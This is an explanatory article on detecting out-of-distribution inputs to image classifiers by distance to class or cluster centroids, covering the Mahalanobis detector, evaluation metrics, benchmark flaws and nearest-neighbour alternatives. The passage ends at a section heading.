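# Out-of-distribution detection by distance to cluster centroids, and its use in uncertainty estimates and gating decisions

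## What the detector does and how it is scored

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising, while a machine-learning model is in use, inputs that come from a different source than its training data. A classifier trained only to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs will label any image as one or the other, even an X-ray or an airplane. A detector runs beside the classifier and scores how unfamiliar each input is. Much of the work on OOD detection in deep learning goes back to *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016), which set out the task, some test datasets and a simple detector for later methods to be compared against.

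A trained network turns every input into a list of numbers, and training examples of the same class tend to land near one another. The detector measures the distance from a new input to the nearest of these groups and treats a large distance as a sign that the input is out-of-distribution. The best-known version comes from *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018).

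### One image through the pipeline

To classify a new photograph of a cat, the cat-and-dog classifier passes the pixels through its layers. The layer just before the output produces a vector, often several hundred numbers long, called the embedding or the image's features. The last layer converts the embedding into logits, one raw score per class. An ordinary classifier reports only the class with the highest logit.

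The detector needs some preparation, once, after training. It runs the training images through the network, averages the embeddings of all the cats, does the same for the dogs, and stores the two averages. These are the centroids. When the new photograph arrives, the detector computes the distance from its embedding to each centroid and keeps the smaller one. If the cat centroid lies 1.2 away and the dog centroid 4.1, the distance score is 1.2. A larger score means a less familiar input. (Lee and colleagues flip the sign, so in their paper a larger score means a more familiar one. They also use the Mahalanobis distance, which divides each direction by how much the training data vary along it.)

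The system then compares the distance with a threshold, say 3. It acts as usual and reports a cat if the distance is below the threshold, and uses a fallback if it is above. According to *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023), the fallback can be asking a person, steering towards a safe state or declining to predict. None of this requires retraining the network, which is a good part of the method's appeal.

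Read as a quantity, the score describes how uncertain a prediction is. Compared with a threshold, it switches behaviour between acting and falling back.

### Why the classifier's own confidence falls short

Classifiers already produce something that looks like a measure of doubt. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

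The softmax confidence is the largest of the class probabilities. With two classes, it depends only on the gap between the logits. Logits of 4 for cat and 0 for dog give 98.2% cat, and so do logits of 1 and −3, although the evidence for either animal is much weaker in the second case. Softmax divides 100% among the known classes and leaves no share for "neither".

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a classifier trained on cats and dogs may be confident and wrong about an airplane whenever the airplane has the features that separate cats from dogs. In a made-up embedding of two numbers, the cat centroid is at (−2, 0) and the dog centroid is at (2, 0). The last layer uses only the first number, and the logit gap in favour of cat is −2 times that number. A typical cat then gets a gap of 4 and a confidence of 98.2%, while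 an airplane at (−3, 8) gets a gap of 6 and a higher confidence of 99.8%. The airplane is about 8.1 from the cat centroid, so a detector with a threshold of 3 flags it. The example favours the detector, because nothing in the training required the network to compute the second number.

The effect is easy to produce. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested a classifier of handwritten digits and found that its average confidence was 91% on random noise and 92% on printed letters. These confidences are misleading at face value, but they still rank inputs tolerably well. A randomly chosen digit scored higher than a randomly chosen noise image about 90% of the time.

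*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) also gives a theoretical result about ReLU networks, a common kind whose units set negative values to zero. These networks divide the input space into finitely many regions and compute a linear function (plus a constant) in each. An input that is scaled up far enough stays in one region, where the logits grow at constant and generally different rates. The gap between them then widens without limit, and the confidence tends to 100%. Because the last layer is linear, the gap can widen without limit only if the embedding moves away from every centroid without limit. In this extreme case, the distance score therefore rises where the softmax confidence is most wrong. The theorem does not directly cover images, whose pixel values have fixed bounds. Hein and colleagues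 saw no way to prevent the problem without changing the architecture. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) changes it by adding an output class that comes to dominate the others far from the data.

### Kinds of shift

In-distribution (ID) inputs come from the same source as the training data. In experiments, they are the held-out test split of the training dataset. OOD inputs come from a different source and can differ in two ways. In a semantic shift, the inputs belong to classes the model never learned, like the airplane, so none of its available answers is right. A covariate shift changes how inputs look but not their correct labels, so a blurred photograph or a cartoon of a dog should still be labeled "dog".

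Whether a detector should flag the blurred dog depends on what it is for. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, counts such images as ID because a good classifier should recognise them. It includes them only in a separate "full-spectrum" test, which was much harder for all the detectors it evaluated.

Researchers also separate near-OOD inputs, which closely resemble the training data, from far-OOD inputs, which clearly do not. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes such as birds and trucks, Zhang and colleagues count photographs of other objects as near and handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenery as far. For ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they found it too ambiguous to separate near from far by meaning, so they grouped the datasets by how badly detectors did on them. This is a little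 circular, because it makes near-OOD inputs harder to detect almost by definition, whereas on CIFAR-10 their greater difficulty is a finding.

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2026) instead measures how closely the datasets resemble each other. It embeds them with CLIP, a separate model trained on images and captions, and clusters the distances into near, mid and far. House numbers are mid for CIFAR-10 by this measure, but Zhang and colleagues classed them as far, so it is worth checking the labels before comparing two papers.

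### AUROC and FPR95

Suppose a detector gives ten test images these distance scores:

| Source | Distance scores |
|---|---|
| ID | 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 |
| OOD | 5, 6, 8, 9, 10 |

AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", is the probability that a random OOD input gets a larger distance score than a random ID input. The five OOD images and five ID images form 25 pairs. The OOD image has the larger score in all but two of them, where OOD scores of 5 and 6 fall below an ID score of 7, so the AUROC is 23/25, or 0.92. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average. Computing AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold.

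FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs; lower is better. No threshold can accept exactly 95% of five ID images, so here the threshold has to accept all five, which puts it at 7. The detector then also accepts the OOD images at 5 and 6, so FPR95 is 40%. The threshold is this high because of one unusual ID image. A threshold of 4.5 would reject every OOD image but would also flag that ID image as OOD, which is a false alarm.

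A false positive here is an OOD input that the detector wrongly accepts, not a false alarm, because papers in this field usually call ID the *positive* class. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) follows this convention. Lee and colleagues report the "true negative rate at 95% true positive rate", which is the share of OOD inputs correctly rejected, or 1 minus FPR95. In the example it is 60%. Their headline gain over the earlier method of Liang and colleagues is from 45.6% to 90.9%, with CIFAR-100 (a 100-class relative of CIFAR-10) as ID and scene photographs as OOD. This is equivalent to a fall in FPR95 from 54.4% to 9.1%.

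Zhang and colleagues instead treat OOD as the positive class. Their FPR@95 is the share of ID inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of the OOD ones. On the ten scores above, catching every OOD image also flags one ID image in five, so the same detector's FPR@95 is 20% instead of 40%. AUROC is the same under both conventions, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, so it is safer to compare across papers.

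### How benchmarks work, and how they go wrong

The usual evaluation treats one labelled dataset as ID, trains a classifier on it or uses an existing one, and treats other datasets with different classes as OOD. Zhang and colleagues reviewed the evaluations in more than 100 papers and found no consistent pattern in the choice of datasets. Some researchers also tuned their detectors on images from the same OOD datasets they tested on, although a deployed system has no advance samples of the OOD inputs it will receive. Liang and colleagues, for example, held out 1,000 images from each OOD dataset for tuning.

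OpenOOD is an attempt to standardize this evaluation with a shared code base and leaderboard, fixed datasets, some 40 methods, and OOD tuning images whose classes do not overlap with those of the OOD test images. On its ImageNet-1K benchmark, plain softmax confidence reaches an AUROC of 76.0% on near-OOD images and 85.2% on far-OOD images. No method is best on every benchmark. For example, ASH, which prunes and simplifies the activations in a late layer, has the best near-OOD result on ImageNet-1K among methods that do not change training (78.2%), but on CIFAR-10 it reaches only 75.3%, compared with 88.0% for softmax confidence.

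A more awkward problem is that images in the common OOD test sets often contain ID objects, because ImageNet-1K's classes cover so much of the visual world. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each test set and found ID objects in 59.5% of those from Places (scenery) and 57.0% of those from Species (plants, animals and fungi). Some classes overlap outright, such as "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet, while other images contain an ID object by accident, such as a zebra in a picture of a "striped" texture.

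Such images penalise good models. One example is a photograph of an empty desert road with a pole beside it. A strong network recognised the pole, which is an ImageNet class, and was confident, which the benchmark counted as an error. A weaker network missed the pole, had low confidence and was scored as correctly rejecting the image. The contamination also sets a minimum for the error rate. If a detector accepts ID objects in Species at the same 95% rate as elsewhere, its FPR95 will be roughly 54% (0.95 × 57%) even if it rejects every truly foreign image. Removing the contaminated images helped both detectors that Bitterwolf and colleagues examined in this way. On Species, the gain was 33.2% for the Mahalanobis detector and 25.6% for softmax confidence. Contamination can therefore also distort comparisons between methods, and here it put the distance-based detector at a disadvantage.

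As a remedy, Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), a set of 5,879 images in 64 classes, and checked each image by eye. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes a later, larger hand-curated set, ImageNet-OOD, with 31,807 images in 637 classes. OpenOOD's near-OOD score on ImageNet-1K averages results on NINCO and SSB-hard, and Bitterwolf and colleagues found ID objects in 41.6% of the SSB-hard images they sampled. Near-OOD averages on ImageNet therefore deserve some suspicion.

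### The other two families

Alternatives to distance detectors include generative likelihoods and scores from the output layer, such as softmax confidence, the largest logit and refinements of these. Output-layer scores take little compute, and simple ones remain hard to beat, but they measure label uncertainty, which is doubt about which known label is right. Li and colleagues tested 14 ImageNet models and found an average FPR95 above 60% for scores of this kind. A score can also separate in-distribution from out-of-distribution inputs well without being a usable probability. ODIN, by Liang and colleagues, divides the logits by a constant as large as 1,000 before the softmax, which pushes every confidence on a ten-class problem towards one tenth. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) warns that the result may no longer be meaningful as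 confidence.

Generative detectors model how probable an input is under the training data, without using a classifier. However, an input can be rare in the training data without being OOD. Li and colleagues use an example in which ID inputs are numbers drawn from a bell curve around 0 and OOD inputs are drawn from an equally wide one around 2. The value 2 is more probable under the ID curve than −3 is, but it is far more likely to be OOD. Even a perfect model of the ID data would therefore rank these two values in the wrong order. Zhang and colleagues left generative methods out of OpenOOD, noting that none had yet been shown to scale to ImageNet.

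## Class centroids and the Mahalanobis distance

Lee and colleagues also model how probable an input is, but they use the network's embeddings instead of the pixels, and they start from an already trained classifier. They assume that the embeddings of each class form a Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud, and that all the clouds have the same shape and orientation and differ only in where their centres lie. An input far from every cloud counts as OOD.

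### The means, the covariance and the score

Let $f(x)$ be the embedding of an input $x$. If class $c$ has $N_c$ training examples and $y_i$ is the label of example $x_i$, the centroid of the class is

$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} f(x_i)$$

The shape of the clouds comes from a tied covariance, which is one covariance matrix for all classes. With $N$ training examples in total, it is

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{c}\;\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}\big(f(x_i)-\mu_c\big)\big(f(x_i)-\mu_c\big)^{\top}$$

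Each term uses an embedding's deviation from the centroid of its own class, so the gaps between classes do not add to the spread. The diagonal of $\Sigma$ holds the variance of each coordinate, and the other entries record how pairs of coordinates rise and fall together. The distance score is the smallest squared Mahalanobis distance to a class centroid:

$$D(x) = \min_c\, \big(f(x)-\mu_c\big)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,\big(f(x)-\mu_c\big)$$

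The inverse covariance divides each squared deviation by the variance in that direction. Suppose the training embeddings have a variance of 4 along one axis and 0.25 along the other. A point 2 units from the centroid along the wide axis scores $2^2/4 = 1$, while a point 2 units away along the narrow axis scores $2^2/0.25 = 16$. Both points are at the same Euclidean distance from the centroid, but training examples often fall 2 units away along the wide axis and almost never do along the narrow one.

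The off-diagonal entries do the same for slanted clouds. If two coordinates each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9, the cloud is long and thin along the diagonal. The point (1, 1), which lies along the cloud, scores about 1.05, while (1, −1), which lies across it, scores 20.

Squaring the distance does not change the order of the inputs, so it has no effect on AUROC, and a threshold of 3 on the distance becomes 9 on the score. Real scores are much larger than these because each of several hundred directions contributes. The squared distance from an example to its own centroid, averaged over the training set, equals the number of coordinates in the embedding, so a score of several hundred can be normal.

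One practical reason to share a covariance matrix across classes is that a single class may have too few examples to estimate its own. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, and the ResNet (a common type of image network) that Lee and colleagues used has an embedding of 512 numbers. With only 500 images, a class's covariance matrix would have no variance in some of the 512 directions, so it would have no inverse. Pooling the deviations of all 50,000 images from their class centroids normally avoids this. Some directions may still have almost no variance, which makes dividing by it unstable. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026), which applies the detector to recordings of brain activity, therefore adds 0.00001 to each diagonal entry before inverting the matrix.

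### The argument from softmax, and its gap

Lee and colleagues justify the Gaussian assumption by a link to the softmax classifier. Suppose that the embeddings of each class really are Gaussian with a tied covariance, and that class $c$ makes up a share $\pi_c$ of the data. Write $d_c^2$ for the squared Mahalanobis distance to centroid $c$. Because the classes share a covariance, their densities differ only through the factor $e^{-d_c^2/2}$, and Bayes' rule gives the probability of each class as

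$$P(c \mid x) = \frac{\pi_c\, e^{-d_c^2/2}}{\sum_j \pi_j\, e^{-d_j^2/2}}$$

Multiplying out the square (and writing $f$ for $f(x)$) gives

$$-\tfrac12 d_c^2 = -\tfrac12 f^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}f \;+\; \mu_c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}f \;-\; \tfrac12\mu_c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$$

The first term on the right does not depend on the class, so it cancels between the top and bottom of the fraction. What remains is a softmax over logits of the form $w_c^{\top}f + b_c$, with

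$$w_c = \Sigma^{-1}\mu_c, \qquad b_c = -\tfrac12\mu_c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c + \log \pi_c$$

A classifier's last layer has this form, so Lee and colleagues conclude that the features of a trained softmax classifier "might also follow the class-conditional Gaussian distribution".

The "might" is necessary because the derivation shows only that Gaussian classes with a tied covariance lead to a softmax. Classes that are not Gaussian can lead to one too, as the made-up cat-and-dog classifier from the previous section shows. Its centroids are at (−2, 0) and (2, 0), and its logit gap in favour of cat is −2 times the first number. Equally common Gaussian classes with a variance of 2 along the first number produce exactly this classifier.

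If the second number has a variance of 1, the airplane at (−3, 8) has squared distances of 64.5 to the cats and 76.5 to the dogs. Half the difference is 6, which is the logit gap the classifier computed. If the variance is instead 100, the squared distances fall to 1.14 and 13.14. Half the difference is still 6 and the classifier is unchanged, but the airplane's distance to the cats is now typical of a cat. The classifier's output doesn't show which variance is right, or whether the second number follows a bell curve.

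The term that cancels in the softmax matters most to the detector because it grows as an input moves away from all the classes at once. The link to softmax therefore does not justify this term, which is the part of the score that identifies the airplane as out-of-distribution.

Lee and colleagues support the assumption mainly with classification accuracy. They assigned each test image to the class with the nearest centroid and compared the accuracy with that of the network's own softmax. For a ResNet on CIFAR-10, the nearest centroid was right 94.13% of the time and softmax 93.61%. On CIFAR-100, the nearest centroid was slightly less accurate than softmax with a ResNet (77.86% and 78.08%) and further behind with a DenseNet, another image network (74.01% and 77.64%). With an 18-layer ResNet on ImageNet, it was about five percentage points less accurate than softmax.

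This shows that the centroids are in sensible places, but not that the clouds are Gaussian, because the common term cancels in this comparison too and accuracy depends only on the borders between classes. The assumption has to be tested on the embeddings themselves. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, call the tied covariance implausible, and Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found clear violations in several ImageNet models. The detector can still work when the assumption fails, but the assumption then can't explain why it works.

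### Two additions

The full 2018 method has two further parts, the first of which is a small change to the input. The detector computes how the distance to the nearest centroid changes with each pixel, moves every pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that lowers the distance, and then measures the distance again. Adversarial attacks use the same kind of step to make a classifier fail.

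The step makes every input look more familiar, including OOD inputs, but it helps detection if it lowers the scores of ID inputs more. For example, if it lowers an ID image's score from 50 to 30 and an OOD image's score from 60 to 55, the gap between them grows from 10 to 25. *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks* (Anthony and Kamnitsas, 2023) reports that experiments show the distance typically changes faster for ID inputs. ODIN, an earlier method by Liang and colleagues, uses a similar step to raise the softmax confidence.

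The second addition uses several layers. Layers before the last one also produce vectors, and they retain details of the input that the last layer may drop. Lee and colleagues took the output of each block of layers, averaged each channel over the image to get one number per channel, and computed a separate set of centroids and a separate tied covariance for each block. They then combined the distances in a weighted sum. For a new input $x$, the whole procedure is:

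1. At layer $\ell$, find the class $\hat c$ whose centroid is nearest to the layer's vector $f_\ell(x)$.
2. Change the input to lower that distance: $\hat x = x - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, d^2_{\ell,\hat c}(x)\big)$.
3. Run $\hat x$ through the network and record the smallest squared distance at layer $\ell$, over all classes, as $D_\ell$.
4. Repeat the first three steps for every chosen layer, starting each time from the original input.
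5. Return $\sum_\ell \alpha_\ell D_\ell$ as the distance score.

Taking the sign in step 2 makes every pixel move by the same amount, however strongly it affects the distance. The weights $\alpha_\ell$ come from a logistic regression, a model that finds the weighted sum that best separates two labelled groups. A layer that does not help separate the groups gets a weight near zero.

The plain distance requires tuning only the threshold. The additions also require choosing $\varepsilon$ and one weight per layer.

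### How much the additions contributed

Lee and colleagues tested the parts separately on a 34-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. The OOD images came from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The middle column gives the share of SVHN images rejected when 95% of ID images are accepted.

| Detector | OOD rejected (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 32.47 | 89.88 |
| ODIN | 86.55 | 96.65 |
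| Plain Mahalanobis distance | 54.51 | 93.92 |
| Distance with input perturbation | 92.26 | 98.30 |
| Distance with several layers | 91.45 | 98.37 |
| Distance with both | 96.42 | 99.14 |

The plain distance rejected 22 percentage points more of the house numbers than softmax confidence did, but 32 points fewer than ODIN. It accepted 45% of them, which would be hard to defend in a safety check. The two additions raised the rejection rate by another 42 points, so they account for much of the result that made the method well known.

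ODIN perturbs its inputs, so comparing it with the plain distance is a little unfair to the distance. When both methods use perturbation, the distance scores 92.26% and ODIN scores 86.55%. On this one pair of datasets, the distance looks like a better basis than softmax, but by a much smaller margin than the gap between 32% and 96% suggests.

Perturbation does not always help much. Anthony and Kamnitsas trained a ResNet on chest X-rays of patients without implanted devices and used X-rays showing pacemakers as OOD inputs. At the last hidden layer, the plain distance had an AUROC of 57.1%, and perturbation raised it only to 57.4%, even with $\varepsilon$ chosen for the task.

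### The data that tuned the weights

Lee and colleagues used 1,000 ID images and 1,000 OOD images to fit the weights and choose $\varepsilon$. Like Liang and colleagues, they took these OOD images from the same dataset as the OOD test images. A detector tested on house numbers had therefore been tuned on 1,000 other house numbers labelled "OOD", which makes the task closer to ordinary classification than to recognising unfamiliar inputs.

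Lee and colleagues also repeated the tuning with altered ID images in place of OOD images. They altered the images with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a simple adversarial attack that shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the classifier's error. The table shows some of the ResNet results, again as the percentage of OOD images rejected. TinyImageNet contains small photographs of objects in 200 classes, and LSUN photographs of scenes.

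| ID | OOD | Distance, tuned on OOD | Distance, tuned on FGSM | ODIN, tuned on OOD | ODIN, tuned on FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 96.4 | 75.8 | 86.6 | 40.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 98.9 | 98.1 | 73.8 | 70.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 91.9 | 41.9 | 62.7 | 12.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 90.9 | 70.3 | 49.2 | 33.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 90.9 | 56.6 | 45.6 | 31.6 |

In the last row, which is the paper's headline comparison, 90.9% drops to 56.6% when the method is tuned without OOD images. The paper's claim that the method maintains its performance when tuned this way holds for some dataset pairs, such as CIFAR-10 and LSUN, but clearly fails for others.

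The advantage over ODIN is more robust. Under FGSM tuning, the distance method still rejected more OOD images than ODIN in all 18 combinations of network and datasets. In 15 of them, it also outperformed the version of ODIN tuned on OOD images. In the other three, the OOD images were house numbers.

Kamoi and Kobayashi tested the full method on OOD datasets other than the one used to tune it. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, the AUROC on TinyImageNet was 98.2% after tuning on TinyImageNet and 58.4% after tuning on images of house numbers. On LSUN it fell from 98.2% to 43.4%, which is worse than chance. The detector usually gave LSUN's scene photographs a lower distance score than CIFAR-100 images. Tuning on TinyImageNet and testing on house numbers worked much better (90.9%), and mismatched tuning barely lowered the AUROC for a network trained on house numbers. The size of the drop therefore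 depends on the combination of datasets, and an operator could not know it in advance.

The problem persists on newer benchmarks. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compared the weighted version with the plain distance at the layer before the output. On three medical imaging tasks, the weighted version had a mean AUROC of 98.41%, against 83.51% for the plain distance. On ImageNet-1K, the weighted version had 54.41%, against 89.83% for the plain distance. The fitted weights also changed considerably with the OOD dataset used for tuning. Weights tuned on representative OOD images can evidently be very good, so the weighted version may suit a system that has images of its likely OOD inputs, such as a factory camera with images of past contaminants, but it offers much less assurance for unforeseen inputs.

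### What later work kept

These results are now mostly of historical interest. Müller and Hein report that the field now uses only the features just before the logits. *MahaVar* (2026) likewise defines the Mahalanobis detector by class means and a tied covariance at that layer. Müller and Hein also describe the detector as having no hyperparameters (settings that a person must tune), which is true only without the additions.

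Some recent papers still use the layered version. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) tests both versions and fits the layer weights on FGSM images, so it needs no OOD dataset for them. *TrustMix* (2026) finds that intermediate layers improve the signal in deeper networks, and it averages the distances over the blocks, so there are no weights to fit. The best layer varies with the kind of OOD input, so returning to a single layer avoids the tuning problem but makes detection worse for some kinds.

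The scores of 2018 therefore say little about the detector that most people now mean by "Mahalanobis distance". Krumpl and colleagues give averages over the OOD test sets of the OpenOOD benchmark, where the plain distance had these AUROCs:

| ID | Plain Mahalanobis distance (%) | Softmax confidence (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.66 | 87.97 |
| CIFAR-100 | 63.83 | 78.55 |
| ImageNet-1K | 89.83 | 77.94 |

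The plain distance was well ahead on ImageNet-1K and well behind on CIFAR-100. Lee and colleagues had reported AUROCs of about 98% on CIFAR-100, but they used both additions and tuned on OOD images. The two papers also used different networks and OOD datasets, so the additions may not explain the whole difference. Still, the plain distance is likely to score below 98%.

### Adding a class

One attraction of centroids is that a new class needs no retraining. Suppose the cat-and-dog system keeps flagging rabbits, and someone collects and labels a set of rabbit photographs. The system runs them through the unchanged network, averages their embeddings to get a rabbit centroid and computes their covariance $\Sigma_{\text{new}}$ around it. If there were $C$ classes before, Lee and colleagues update the tied covariance as

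$$\Sigma \leftarrow \frac{C}{C+1}\,\Sigma + \frac{1}{C+1}\,\Sigma_{\text{new}}$$

This gives every class equal weight, while the original formula weights each class by its number of examples. The two are equivalent when all classes are the same size. From then on, an input near the rabbit centroid gets a low distance score, and the nearest-centroid rule can label it "rabbit".

The procedure works only if the existing network already separates rabbits from cats and dogs. Lee and colleagues assume that features learned on enough classes should also serve for new ones. They tested this by training a ResNet on half of the CIFAR-100 classes and adding the other half one at a time. They measured the area under the curve that plots accuracy on the old classes against accuracy on the new ones. The Mahalanobis rule reached 40.0%, ordinary distance to the centroids 32.9%, and a softmax layer retrained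 at each step 32.7%. When they started from all of CIFAR-100 and added 100 ImageNet classes, the figures were 22.1%, 17.1% and 15.6%. The Mahalanobis rule did best in both tests, but its scores were still low, and adding a centroid is a stopgap that takes less computation than training the network on the new class.

### Memory and time

The detector stores one centroid per class and one covariance matrix. With $C$ classes and embeddings of $d$ numbers, this comes to $(C + d) \times d$ numbers, the same as storing $C + d$ embeddings. To keep their comparison fair, Lee and colleagues let the retrained softmax layer keep $C + d$ old examples, where $d$ was 512.

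One of the ImageNet models that Müller and Hein tested has an embedding of 1,024 numbers. With 1,000 classes, the detector stores about 2.1 million numbers, or roughly 8 megabytes at four bytes each. A separate covariance for every class would take about 4 gigabytes. The detector's size does not depend on the number of training examples, which are no longer needed once the averages have been computed.

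Preparation takes one pass of the training data through the network and one matrix inversion. *TrustMix* describes this computation as negligible compared with training. Scoring a new input also adds little computation, since the network computes the embedding anyway. Krumpl and colleagues timed a more elaborate detector, which joins features from several layers before measuring the distance, on a ResNet trained on ImageNet-1K. The detector added less than 1% to the running time when the network processed at least 16 images at once.

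The input perturbation takes far more computation. It requires a backward pass through the network to find the direction of the step and another forward pass to measure the new distance, and the full 2018 method repeats both for every layer it uses.

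## Choosing the reference points: classes, clusters or single examples

The Mahalanobis detector compares each new input with one centroid per class, so it needs labelled training data and works best when every class forms a single compact cluster. When the data has no labels or a class forms several clusters, a detector can instead use centroids found by a clustering algorithm, one centroid for all the data, or the training examples themselves.

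### Procedures and storage

The usual way to find centroids without labels is k-means clustering. The user chooses the number of clusters, $K$, and the algorithm places $K$ initial centres among the training embeddings. It assigns every embedding to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of the embeddings assigned to it, and repeats these steps until the centres stop moving. The detector then uses the clusters as it would use classes.

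With $K = 1$, the detector averages all the training embeddings into one centroid and computes one covariance matrix around it. Unlike the tied covariance, this matrix includes the variation between classes, so directions in which the classes differ get a large variance and count for less in the distance.

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, do without averages altogether. Their k-nearest-neighbour (k-NN) detector works as follows:

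1. After training, run every training example through the network, scale its embedding to length 1 and store it.
2. Scale the new input's embedding to length 1 as well, and compute its Euclidean distance to every stored embedding.
3. Sort these distances and return the $k$-th smallest as the distance score.

With $k = 1$, one nearby training example is enough to make an input look familiar, while a larger $k$ requires more. The method needs no labels, no covariance matrix and no assumption about how the embeddings are distributed. Sun and colleagues ran a standard test of whether the embeddings of each class were Gaussian, and it rejected normality for every class. This is weaker evidence against a Gaussian model than it may seem, because with a large sample such a test also rejects normality when the deviations are small and harmless.

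The price is storage. For an ImageNet-1K network with an embedding of 2,048 numbers, at four bytes per number and about 1,000 training images per class, the detectors need roughly this much:

| Reference points | Storage |
|---|---|
| One centroid and its covariance | 17 MB |
| 1,000 class centroids and a tied covariance | 25 MB |
| Every training example | 8 GB |
| A random 1% of the training examples | 80 MB |

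A thousand k-means clusters with a shared covariance take up the same 25 MB as the classes. The last row is a serious option because when Sun and colleagues kept 1% of the ImageNet examples and reduced $k$ from 1,000 to 10, FPR95 rose only from 38.5% to 39.2%.

### When the centroid falls in empty space

Suppose the training photographs of dogs include close-ups of faces and distant shots of running dogs, and the network maps the two kinds to separate regions of the embedding space. In a made-up two-dimensional embedding, five close-ups lie at (−5, 0), (−4, 1), (−4, 0), (−4, −1) and (−3, 0), and five distant shots lie at the mirror-image points, from (3, 0) to (5, 0). The class centroid is (0, 0), and none of the photographs lie near it.

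An OOD input that lands at (0, 0) gets a distance score of zero, while a new distant shot at (4, 0.5) gets a higher score. The first two rows below give squared Mahalanobis distances and the last gives a plain Euclidean distance without the scaling to length 1, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Reference points | OOD input at (0, 0) | New dog at (4, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| One class centroid | 0 | 1.6 |
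| Two k-means centroids | 40 | 0.6 |
| Second-nearest training example | 3 | 0.5 |

With a single centroid, any threshold that accepts dogs also accepts the OOD input. Two centroids solve the problem, but only if someone knows that two are needed. The neighbour distance also solves it, and doesn't require knowing how many centroids to use.

Text generation models have no short list of classes that could each get a centroid. Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo (2022), in *RAINPROOF*, plotted the embeddings of translation models and found several separate groups, with the overall mean lying among them. They present this as a failure of the Mahalanobis distance. But the plot has only two dimensions, so it can't show that OOD sentences lie close to the mean in the full embedding space.

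Their detection results were better. Mahalanobis distance to a single mean detected sentences in the wrong language, such as Catalan given to a model that translates Spanish, with an AUROC of 0.92, against 0.87 for softmax confidence. On unfamiliar kinds of dialogue, the scores were 0.84 and 0.66. The distance did slightly worse than softmax confidence only on unfamiliar subject matter, such as medical text (0.78 against 0.79).

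One of the detectors that Darrin and colleagues propose averages the model's word probabilities over the whole output and finds the most similar average in a reference set, which makes it a kind of nearest-neighbour method. It did better than the single mean on subject matter (0.86) and dialogue (0.86) but worse on languages (0.88). It also uses probabilities instead of embeddings, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of using single examples.

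### How training shapes the clusters

Whether a class forms one compact cloud depends partly on the training method. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar inputs nearby embeddings and dissimilar inputs distant ones. Supervised contrastive learning (SupCon) treats all images of a class as similar. SimCLR, a common self-supervised version, uses no labels and treats only altered copies of the same image, such as two different crops, as similar.

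Sinhamahapatra, Koner and colleagues (2022), in *Is it all a cluster game?*, compared both methods with cross-entropy, the standard way to train a classifier. They trained a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with each method and measured how well the classes separated in the embedding. If $a$ is the distance between members of the same cluster and $b$ the distance to members of the closest other cluster, the separation is

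$$\frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

Distances of $a = 1$ and $b = 4$ give a score of 0.75, while overlapping clusters give scores near or below zero. SupCon separated the classes best, and cross-entropy also did quite well. With SimCLR, the classes separated a little early in training and then hardly any further. Cats and dogs were poorly separated under all three methods.

k-means confirmed the picture for SupCon. When Sinhamahapatra and colleagues asked for ten clusters without giving the algorithm any labels, the purity, which is the share of a cluster's images that belong to its most common class, was around 90%. For a network of this kind, k-means and class labels give nearly the same reference points, and the detection results were nearly the same too.

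Sinhamahapatra and colleagues measured the radius that contains 95% of each cluster's training images and found that the largest was almost 2.5 times the smallest. In most of their tests, scoring inputs relative to their own cluster gave a slightly lower AUROC than scoring them all on one scale, even though the difference in radius suggests that each cluster should have its own threshold.

### Why one centroid can be enough

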